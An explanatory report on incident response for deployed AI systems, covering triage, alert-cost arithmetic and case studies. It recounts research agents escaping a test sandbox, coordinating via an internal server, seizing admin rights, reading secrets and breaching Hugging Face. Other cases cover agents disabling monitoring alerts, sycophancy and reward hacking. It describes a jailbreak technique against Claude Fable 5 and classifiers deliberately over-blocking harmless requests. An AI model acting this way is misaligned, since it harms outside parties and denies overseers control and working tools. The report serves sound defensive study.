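# Incident response for deployed AI systems: triage, information needs and situation reporting

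## What is an AI incident, and who responds to it?

AI incident response is the work a developer does when a deployed AI system fails or is about to fail. The developer has to find out what is happening, stop it from growing, repair the cause and tell the people who need to know. Most of the method comes from computer security, where response teams have existed for decades. Applying it to AI is much newer. In September 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams noted in *Deployment corrections* that there was very little public work on what to do once a dangerous model had reached its users.

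### The parts of a deployed system

Following one request to a chatbot helps show what can go wrong. A customer signs in to an account and types a question. The developer's software places a system prompt before the question, giving the model standing instructions on how to behave. A classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful, may then check the question. If the question passes, it goes to the model, a very large collection of numbers (its weights) that training has tuned to produce useful text. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. They act by using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A classifier may also check the answer before it reaches the customer, and the service keeps a log. The stored record of one run, called a transcript, contains the messages,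 the tool use and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning.

Any of these parts can fail. A thief may be using the account, a classifier may miss a rephrased request, a tool may give more access than anyone intended, and the log may have expired before anyone tries to read it. A developer can also intervene at any of these parts, though some are much quicker to change than others. Microsoft's undated guidance page *Incident response readiness for AI systems* allows one hour for the first blocks and filters, and days or weeks for changes to classifiers and to the model itself.

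Many customers buy access to a model from a cloud company that runs it on its own machines, rather than from the developer. A developer that decides to withdraw the model may need that company to carry out the decision. O'Brien and colleagues point out that partner companies may hold copies of the weights, and that whoever supplies the computing power may have its own means of monitoring or shutting down a model. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, restrictions like these are largely unenforceable, and their framework excludes such models.

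### Incidents, near misses and jailbreaks

The standard vocabulary comes from the incident response guide (Special Publication 800-61) published by NIST, the US standards agency. The current third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An incident is defined more narrowly as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes", without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate a law, security policy or acceptable use policy. Determining whether an adverse event is an incident often takes further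 analysis.

AI-specific definitions of an incident tend to be based on harm. OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines an event that is only potentially harmful as an "AI hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects.

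The choice of definition matters when, for example, a forum post explains how to make a chatbot give instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and a few hundred people have copied the method but nobody has yet grown anything. The OECD classifies this as a hazard, which is sensible for counting harms, but a response team needs to act before harm occurs. For a response team, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or could soon cause it, and which needs a coordinated response. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, for instance because the developer's own testers found the method first and blocked it.

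The method in the forum post is a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works for a class of harmful behaviours, whereas an ordinary one may work only for a single narrow task. A mass jailbreak is one that many users obtain and use at about the same time. A jailbreak can be universal without being mass, for example if only one researcher knows it, or mass without being universal.

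### The response cycle

NIST's 2012 guide described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that they dropped this cycle because incidents have changed. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, so it could leave its review until the end. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and lessons are worth sharing as soon as the team learns them.

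The 2025 revision uses six functions instead. Three of them go on whether or not anything is wrong: Govern (set the policy), Identify (know the risks) and Protect (put safeguards in place). The other three make up the response itself: Detect (find and analyse possible attacks), Respond (act on what turns up) and Recover (restore what the incident damaged). Lessons from all six are used to make continuous improvements. The new guide no longer gives detailed instructions, because the details change too often for a fixed document, and it lets each organisation keep whatever cycle suits it.

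The AI literature still relies on the older version. O'Brien and colleagues based their four-stage framework for frontier models (the most capable models of their time) on the 2012 guide, and Microsoft still refers readers to that guide for help with exercises. This does little harm, since the old phases correspond fairly closely to the new functions.

1. Preparation. The developer works out which threats it faces, decides in advance which observations will trigger which measures, and writes down who may take which decision. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers whom an outage would hurt. In one example the trigger is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a novel pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to an older one.
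2. Monitoring and analysis. Signals come from repeated tests of the live model, automated reading of requests and answers, outside researchers, users and the press. Staff sort the alerts into real incidents, harmless activity that looks like one (an authorised security test, say) and false alarms. This is the core of triage: deciding quickly, on partial evidence, whether a signal is an incident, how severe it is and who must act.
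3. Execution. The developer alerts authorities and industry partners, judges the severity, and begins containment, which covers any measure that stops an incident from growing, from blocking an account to withdrawing a model. Remediation then goes after the cause. It still matters when containment has come too late: if a user has already circulated the pathogen design, blocking the account retrieves nothing, but changing the model can stop the next person from getting one.
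4. Recovery and follow-up. Somebody has to authorise the model's return, after tests that ideally involve outsiders. Customers need an explanation and perhaps a refund, and the developer reviews why its threat planning missed the problem.

The three researchers illustrate the stages with an invented mass jailbreak. "Company C" has kept its filters intact for six months when the weights of another firm's model leak. People use the leaked model to craft prompts that get past Company C's filters faster than its engineers can patch them. Automated monitoring detects the rise in jailbreaks at about the time users start boasting on Twitter. The company considers keeping its most trusted customers connected, but removes all access because attackers could break into those accounts. It then trains its detection systems against a copy of the leaked model, tests the result and restores service. The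 2023 scenario is not evidence that these measures work, but it illustrates how much the response depends on decisions that people made, or failed to make, beforehand.

### Who does the work

The response team consists of the people a developer assigns to contain, investigate and report an incident. Titles differ between companies, but the jobs are much the same. One person leads the team. Microsoft calls this person the "incident commander" on its security blog and stresses that they weigh the advice of experts and need not have the most expertise. Operations staff change the live system by blocking accounts, adjusting classifiers or taking a model down. Investigators verify that an incident has occurred, collect evidence and look for the cause. Communications staff deal with customers and the press, who sometimes hear of an incident before the company announces it. Lawyers check contracts,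 privacy rules and duties to notify.

Nelson and colleagues assign both containment and investigation to "incident handlers". In a large incident, it makes sense to give these tasks to different people, because Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel, which is hard if the same few engineers are doing both. Senior management usually oversees the team and may keep the most consequential decisions for itself, such as shutting down a critical service. An AI developer also needs the people who trained the model and, depending on the harm, outside specialists, since a security engineer cannot judge, for example, whether a protocol for growing a virus would work.

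Who may shut down a system is less settled. O'Brien and colleagues want the whole process under one clear owner, perhaps a security operations centre, the round-the-clock team that many large firms already have. But they also describe the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota assembly line could pull to halt production, and they decline to recommend how an AI company should divide the authority. A single owner prevents contradictory orders, but if nobody else can stop the system, one hesitant manager can delay the shutdown. A company could combine the two approaches by letting many people stop a system but only one person restart it.

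Cloud platforms further complicate who responds to an incident. NIST's guide calls for a contract that spells out what the provider may do on its own, including immediately deactivating a service. The provider may also be the first to notice an attack, because it can compare events across all its customers.

A company's description of such structures is weak evidence that it is ready for an incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) includes OpenAI's description of its own, which lists formal plans with protocols for AI safety incidents, response leads, on-call rotations, and close coordination among research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. In August 2026, after a serious incident, OpenAI published a technical report that named "centralizing and strengthening its incident response process" as one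 of four areas for repair.

Outside organisations often help with the response too. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and had METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, assess how its models had behaved.

### Response, reporting and sharing

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often lump together as "incident reporting". The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

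Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary and runs in several directions. An example is a developer telling its competitors about a new type of jailbreak before anyone has exploited it. Forum members agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks, among other things. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It normally runs one way, from company to government, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident, in real time and under uncertainty.

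Mixing them up causes practical problems. If joining an exchange of warnings exposes a company to a duty to report, the company will share less. If a reporting deadline assumes that somebody has already found the root cause, the authority will get a premature report. And a law that requires companies to report incidents does not provide the staff to respond to them. The Forum wants companies to share near misses voluntarily and wants precise thresholds to limit formal reporting. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties, but the distinction is valid even if one disagrees with the Forum's preference.

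### How AI differs from ordinary software

In a conventional software incident, the responder reproduces the failure, traces it to a defect, patches the defect and reruns the input to confirm that the patch works. Microsoft argues that AI disrupts several of these steps.

An AI system's outputs vary between runs, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer one time and a refusal the next, even if the system hasn't changed. An engineer who tries a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal therefore learns very little about whether it works, whether the test comes before or after a fix.

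The fault also doesn't lie in any single line of code. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the cause may be the training data, later fine-tuning, a document the system retrieved, the patient's phrasing, or all of these together. Investigators may narrow the list without ever isolating one defect, and Microsoft advises teams to plan for that and not wait for certainty before acting.

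AI incidents can also differ from security incidents in the kind of harm they cause. Security teams classify incidents by confidentiality (has anyone seen data they should not?), integrity (has anyone altered it?) and availability (is the service running?). When a chatbot explains to a stranger how to build a weapon, the case fits none of these categories, because no data has leaked, no record has changed and the service is up. NIST's definition could still cover it, because it includes violations of acceptable-use policies. Microsoft is concerned that if the triage form has no category for the harm, staff will file the case under "other" and it will be overlooked.

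The severity of an incident depends on context, so responders cannot judge it from the number of wrong answers alone. For example, an error rate that is a nuisance in a trivia game is dangerous in a clinic.

Two more differences make AI incidents harder to handle. A gap in a classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Developers also often protect privacy by logging little, deleting early and anonymising what they keep, which leaves investigators with less evidence. Microsoft's guidance is not backed by case data, and the company sells security products. The mechanisms are still plausible, and one large incident supports at least the point about causes.

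### Evidence from internal testing

That incident began in a test rather than a product. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran the test in a closed environment, with certain safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full ability. The models were running as agents, so they could use tools and work through long tasks on their own. Some of them exploited a flaw in an internal server for software packages, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, informed Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. According to a separate OpenAI account, the model that did most of this was a research model not intended for public release. The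 AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, still lists the event as incident 1604, which is reasonable because the harm fell on an outside company.

The flaw in the package server was an ordinary software bug that engineers could patch, but they could not fix the models' behaviour the same way. OpenAI attributes that behaviour to a combination of impossible test tasks, models that rarely gave up, messages that agents left for one another, and habits that training had rewarded.

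Some of this also applies to deployed products. OpenAI says that reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well, occurs in all current frontier language models. Detecting an intrusion, warning the victim and reconstructing events also involve much the same work wherever the incident starts.

The models in the hacking test ran without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. When the company later repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems fell, in preliminary experiments, to less than one percent of the baseline. OpenAI produced this figure itself, after the fact. The figure also covers only models that strayed on their own, so it is little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against users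 deliberately trying to defeat them, as in a mass jailbreak.

Containment is also less disruptive in a laboratory, because a developer can halt a test run without cutting off a hospital or an emergency service. The records are better too. OpenAI could search the reasoning and outputs of millions of past runs for signs of the same behaviour, while the team behind a consumer product that keeps records only briefly and anonymises inputs would have far less to search.

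## How does a warning become a declared incident?

A warning becomes an incident when someone with the authority to declare one does so. Until then, whoever received the warning is responsible for it. That may be a support worker with an odd ticket or an engineer on the night shift, who usually can't take a model offline or call in outside specialists. A declaration puts an incident lead in charge, brings in the rest of the response team and assigns someone to contain the problem.

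OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet Californian and EU rules, lists the channels through which signals arrive. These include monitoring, users, the press, employees who raise a concern, regulators, and reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's platform. Staff then triage the signals under a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The plan covers more than the law does, so staff can declare an incident they have no duty to report. The framework's section on incidents gives no thresholds for declaring an incident or rating its severity.

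Whoever picks up an alert has to work out whether the activity happened and whether it matters. They can often tell from the logs whether it happened, but judging whether it matters is harder because that may depend on what another team saw a month earlier, or on whether the model was supposed to be doing what set off the alert.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

Both difficulties arose in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The activity took place in internal training and testing, so staff could have stopped it at any point, and they had several chances to do so.

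On May 12, 2026, an AI agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note asking for it on OpenAI's internal package server. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own, and the server became an improvised message board. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI mentions no action that followed. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board in early July.

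On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, the test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff now knew that the activity was real and roughly what it was, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so the staff could easily have treated the alert as expected behaviour. They had also not discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before.

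Heavy agent activity took the server down late on July 4. When responders investigated the outage on July 5, they found an unauthorised user account, changes to the server's configuration and plug-ins that could run commands, which together amounted to an administrator-level compromise. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, on July 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

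The response to the compromised server was quick and competent, but the server was only part of the problem. Leaders knew that agents had taken it over, but they did not know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another, even though one team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. Staff closed the security holes they had found, and the agents resumed work. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website again.

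Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to an investigation came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity related to the package server's access rights. Nobody saw a link to Hugging Face at that point. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They also created an administrator account that responders did not delete until 00:55 the next morning.

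On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and a comparison with Hugging Face's findings connected the two investigations. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked all runs of ExploitGym. Containing the models took longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down one more version that someone had since found running.

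The breach came two weeks after the June 27 alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others, and OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes these signals look clearer than they were. OpenAI has not said how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, and if there were hundreds, overlooking a few would be easier to understand. Even so, the June 27 decision to let the run continue looks poor. The responders had already established that agents were using a shared server to get around the network, which was the difficult part, and continuing gained OpenAI only a test result it could have collected later.

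The July 5 decision is more instructive because it shows that a declaration can be too narrow. Staff declared a server incident, so they only repaired the server. If they had asked what the agents were trying to do and who else had seen them do it, they might have learned of the May and June observations before the evaluations resumed. Incident forms usually have a field for the affected system. For AI systems, it seems worth also asking what the model was doing and whether anyone has seen it do the same elsewhere.

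### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to a severe alert. Under the procedures it described in August 2026, automated monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions and notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and whoever is paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also building a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

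On June 27 the run continued because nobody thought there was sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule makes stopping the default unless somebody has sufficient reason to continue. If everyone meets the targets, a severe alert should lead to a pause within about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on July 19.

It is less clear what the rule would have achieved on June 27, because "false positive" can mean two things. If it means the activity did not happen, the alert was plainly not one, and the run should have stopped. But if it means the activity was harmless or a normal part of the test, the on-call staff could have wrongly dismissed the alert in good faith, well within the 30-minute limit, and the run would have continued.

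OpenAI's revised escalation protocol could close this gap. It is meant to list behaviours that staff must escalate regardless of their own judgement, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. The message board would have counted as unauthorised coordination. The protocol would also specify which teams must take part and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. If a named person had been required to approve the July 7 restart, they might have asked what the agents had been doing.

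Much of the protocol was still a plan when OpenAI published these measures in August. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

OpenAI also claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company returned to this claim in October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first escaped their closed environment and more than 30 hours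 before the breach.

The replay is plausible but weak evidence. OpenAI ran it, nobody outside the company has published a check, and the test case is the same incident that led OpenAI to expand its monitoring. The baseline was also weak, since OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations. Paging someone earlier would have helped only if that person had stopped the run. In June, the run continued after the alert arrived, two weeks before the breach.

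In a live case in September, a model found a way during a training run to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, NDTV Profit reports. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. This case is more informative because the monitor had no prior information about the incident and the company acted on the alert. However, it is only one success, and we can't tell from the cases a monitor caught how many it missed.

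### Is it worth pausing when most alerts are false?

A rule that favours pausing sounds expensive, because most alerts are false. An invented example helps to show when it pays.

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are real incidents. The monitor catches 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags about 500 of the 99,990 harmless sessions, an error rate of half a percent. Staff therefore receive 509 alerts a day, of which 9 are real:

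9 ÷ 509 ≈ 1.8%

Although the monitor is fairly accurate, 98 out of every 100 alerts are false because harmless sessions outnumber real incidents by about ten thousand to one. Even a small error rate on harmless sessions produces far more alerts than the incidents do.

Now suppose that a pause costs 1 unit, whether or not the alert is real, and that a missed incident costs 200. Assume for simplicity that a pause prevents all the harm. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, carrying on costs 200*p* on average and pausing costs 1. Pausing is cheaper when

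200*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.5%

At a probability of 1.8%, carrying on loses an average of about 3.5 units per alert, while pausing loses 1, so the staff should pause even though nearly all the alerts will be false. Over a day, pausing for all 509 alerts loses 509 units and avoids 1,800 units of harm. If the monitor raised more than about 1,800 false alarms a day, the probability would drop below 0.5% and pausing for every alert would lose more than it saved.

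Under OpenAI's rule, staff investigate briefly before the pause. If this lets them dismiss 400 of the 500 false alarms, it saves 400 units, which equals the loss from two missed incidents. So the investigation is worth doing only if staff wrongly dismiss fewer than two of the nine real alerts, leaving aside their time and any harm that occurs while they look. This is a good argument for the word "conclusively" in OpenAI's rule, because staff who dismiss alerts that are only probably false can lose more than they save, even if they are right almost every time.

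The calculation leaves out the effect on staff. At half an hour each, 509 alerts take about 255 hours of work a day, which would occupy 32 people on eight-hour shifts. Someone who has handled 50 alerts has a roughly 40% chance of having seen no real ones. People in that position tend to slow down or assume the next alert is also false, which is known as alarm fatigue. If it led staff to dismiss three of the nine real alerts, the loss would be 600 units, more than the loss from pausing for everything.

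One remedy is to filter out most false alarms before they reach people. OpenAI's system does this in layers, according to NDTV Profit. Small classifiers first scan the patterns inside a model as it works. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. A larger AI model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before the system alerts staff. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

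This should reduce fatigue, but AI systems then dismiss most alerts before any person sees them. Their mistakes are as harmful as a tired engineer's and harder to notice. Automatic pauses avoid that problem in the cases they cover because the work stops before people debate whether it should.

The numbers 1 and 200 are guesses, but the decision doesn't depend on them very closely. With 9 real alerts in 509, pausing is the better choice whenever a missed incident is more than about 57 times as bad as a pause. A team can judge whether it is without knowing exactly how bad either one would be, and the judgement is easy when the choice is between delaying a test and breaking into another company.

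If withdrawing a deployed model causes 20 units of disruption because businesses and hospitals rely on it, the threshold for withdrawal rises to 10%, and a 1.8% chance of a real incident does not justify it. Suspending only the account involved might cause a hundredth as much disruption and still be justified. OpenAI wrote its rule for internal research, where a pause causes little disruption. A company that copied it unchanged for a public service would either shut the service down constantly or, more likely, start ignoring the rule. It would do better to match each alert level to the least disruptive measure that stops the harm, and to decide this in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running.

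The number of real incidents is also a guess, and a harder one to deal with, because a developer can count the nine incidents its monitor catches but not the one it misses. OpenAI tries to find missed cases by further reviewing a random 5% of the activity that passes its first layer. In the example, that would be about 5,000 sessions a day, and the sample would include a missed incident only about once every 20 days, so a developer could easily go a month without learning that its monitor misses anything.

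### Failures that raise no alarm

Some failures never trigger an alert. In spring 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a hostile forum essay its writer admits they "banged out" in an afternoon, attributes the fault to training on ratings from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If this is correct, user ratings could not have served as a warning, because they had taught the model to flatter. In such a case, a tester who finds the model's tone strange may give a better warning, but a triage process that accepts only measurements will discard the complaint.

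Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during testing. Axios notes that both Anthropic and Meta disclosed such cases in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30, about three months after the earliest of these evaluations. It isn't clear from the dates alone whether the company noticed the breaches late or delayed disclosing them. A developer needs better monitoring to fix the first problem and a firmer rule about whom to tell to fix the second.

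A monitor can also be silent because something has switched it off. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reported that OpenAI agents had done this to an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. No outside party appears to have been harmed, but after this case a day without alerts is no longer good evidence that nothing happened. A simple precaution is to trigger an alert on purpose from time to time and check that somebody receives it. OpenAI is adding automated probes that test its controls in a similar way.

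A developer may see much less of its customers' use of a model than of its own. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its coding product, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. For some customers of its most capable models, it runs a version of this monitoring adapted to privacy requirements. NDTV Profit reports that this version does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This is reasonable when an agent misbehaves and the customer wants it stopped, but it works badly when the user is causing the harm, as in a jailbreak, because the user then receives the warning and the response team may not.

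## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

When someone reports that they have jailbroken a model, the response team learns that a safeguard failed at least once, but not what the model produced, whether anyone could do harm with it, or whether the same trick works on other requests. Getting a chatbot to swear and getting it to write a working attack on a hospital's network can both be called jailbreaks. A developer needs a way to tell such cases apart so that it can match its response to the danger.

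### Why jailbreaks have no CVSS

Security teams rate flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that produces a score from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need a password, and how badly they could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. A company can then fix the flaws with the highest scores first.

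AI developers have no accepted way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that developers therefore lack a standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments lack one for deciding when to step in.

CVSS doesn't suit jailbreaks well, because a jailbreak usually doesn't damage the chatbot itself. The size of the harm depends on what the model can do, what it has access to, and what the attacker could already do without it. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks teams should judge severity by consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone.

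An earlier scoring formula, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, misses this. It rates a technique out of 10, basing 25% of the score on the share of AI companies affected, 15% on the share of models affected, 30% on the share of forbidden subjects the technique can be adapted to, and 30% on the fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95.

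Now take a jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only on the single most dangerous of those ten models:

10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 6.65

This jailbreak scores lower than the worked example, although it may be far more dangerous. The formula is reasonable for comparing how widely techniques work, but it has no term for what an attacker gains.

### The safety margin

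Anthropic's approach is to ask how far into forbidden territory a jailbreak gets, which requires some explanation of where the company draws the boundary.

The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk dual uses include writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Professional testers also write them, with permission. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic intends to block all requests in the first two categories and none in the last, but it also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and, by mistake, some benign ones.

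A developer blocks some probably harmless requests as a precaution because a classifier cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones exactly. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100. Most harmful requests score above 60, but a cleverly worded one may score only 40. If the developer blocks everything above 60, that request gets through. If it blocks everything above 35, it catches the request but also blocks many harmless ones that score between 35 and 60. The probably harmless requests blocked as a precaution make up the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

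Anthropic made a similar choice for biology. It launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier and later rewrote the classifier's rules to let more benign questions through. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the launch by weeks or months.

A jailbreak that only gets into the safety margin is minor because the model does something it would normally refuse but that is unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak makes the model do one dangerous thing. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate because an attack often takes several steps and help with one may not be enough. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a text that users of the early ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden request to get an answer.

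A more cautious developer will therefore tend to have more jailbreaks. One model might block 10 dangerous tasks, and another might block the same 10 plus 40 harmless ones. If all the blocks are equally easy to get past, four out of five jailbreaks of the second model will reach something harmless. Counting jailbreaks would still make the second model look less safe than the first.

It would still be a mistake to ignore minor jailbreaks, because the same method may also work for more harmful requests. The developer also decides which blocked outputs are dangerous and which are blocked only as a safety margin, so when it calls a jailbreak "minor", it is partly judging its own product.

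### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. The safeguards were therefore the main barrier between the public and a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

Amazon's researchers soon found a way past them. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. According to The Decoder, executives from other technology companies also took concerns to the administration.

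Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The Next Web (2026) quotes Sacks: "Dario refused." Fortune reports that Sacks also said the government then acted reluctantly and hoped to see the model back soon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* does not mention such a request.

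The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. The government used export-control powers to bar every foreign national from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

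On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after nearly three weeks. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and with whom Anthropic shared the report. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), she says the researchers asked several Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

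Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which it considers less capable, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and allowed only routine defensive work.

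This is a sensible test to run first. If a model that anyone can use will do the same thing without a jailbreak, the jailbreak gives an attacker very little. But the test covers only what Fable 5 did in the report, on code whose flaws the researchers already knew about. It doesn't show what would have happened if someone had used the same three words on difficult code with an undiscovered flaw. That result matters more for severity than the original demonstration does, but Anthropic's post describes no such experiment.

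Anthropic's account also changed somewhat. On June 12 the company described "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it first mentioned exploit code in its June 30 post. Its published categories place exploit development under high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. A script that tests a patch by triggering the flaw is at least close to an exploit, so the finding arguably went beyond the safety margin, even if the output was harmless in practice.

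Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure applies only to the specific technique in the report, and it is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not give the number of trials. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

With the fix, Anthropic again widened the safety margin to stop something it considered harmless. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some users complained within days that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

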